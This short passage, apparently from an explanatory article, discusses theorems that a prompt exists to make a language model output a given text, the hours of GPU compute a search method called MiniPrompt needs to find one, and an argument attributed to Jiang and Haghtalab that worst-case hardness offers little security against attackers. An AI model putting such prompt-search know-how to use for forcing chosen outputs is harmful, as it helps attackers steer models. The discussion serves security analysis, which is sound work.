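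These theorems prove that an input exists, but not how much computation it takes to find one. MiniPrompt took from a few minutes to about ten hours per text on one graphics processor for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, depending on how short a prompt was enough to produce the text. Jiang and Haghtalab add that even a proof that the search is hard in the worst case would offer little security, because an attacker needs to succeed only on some targets, and those may be easy.
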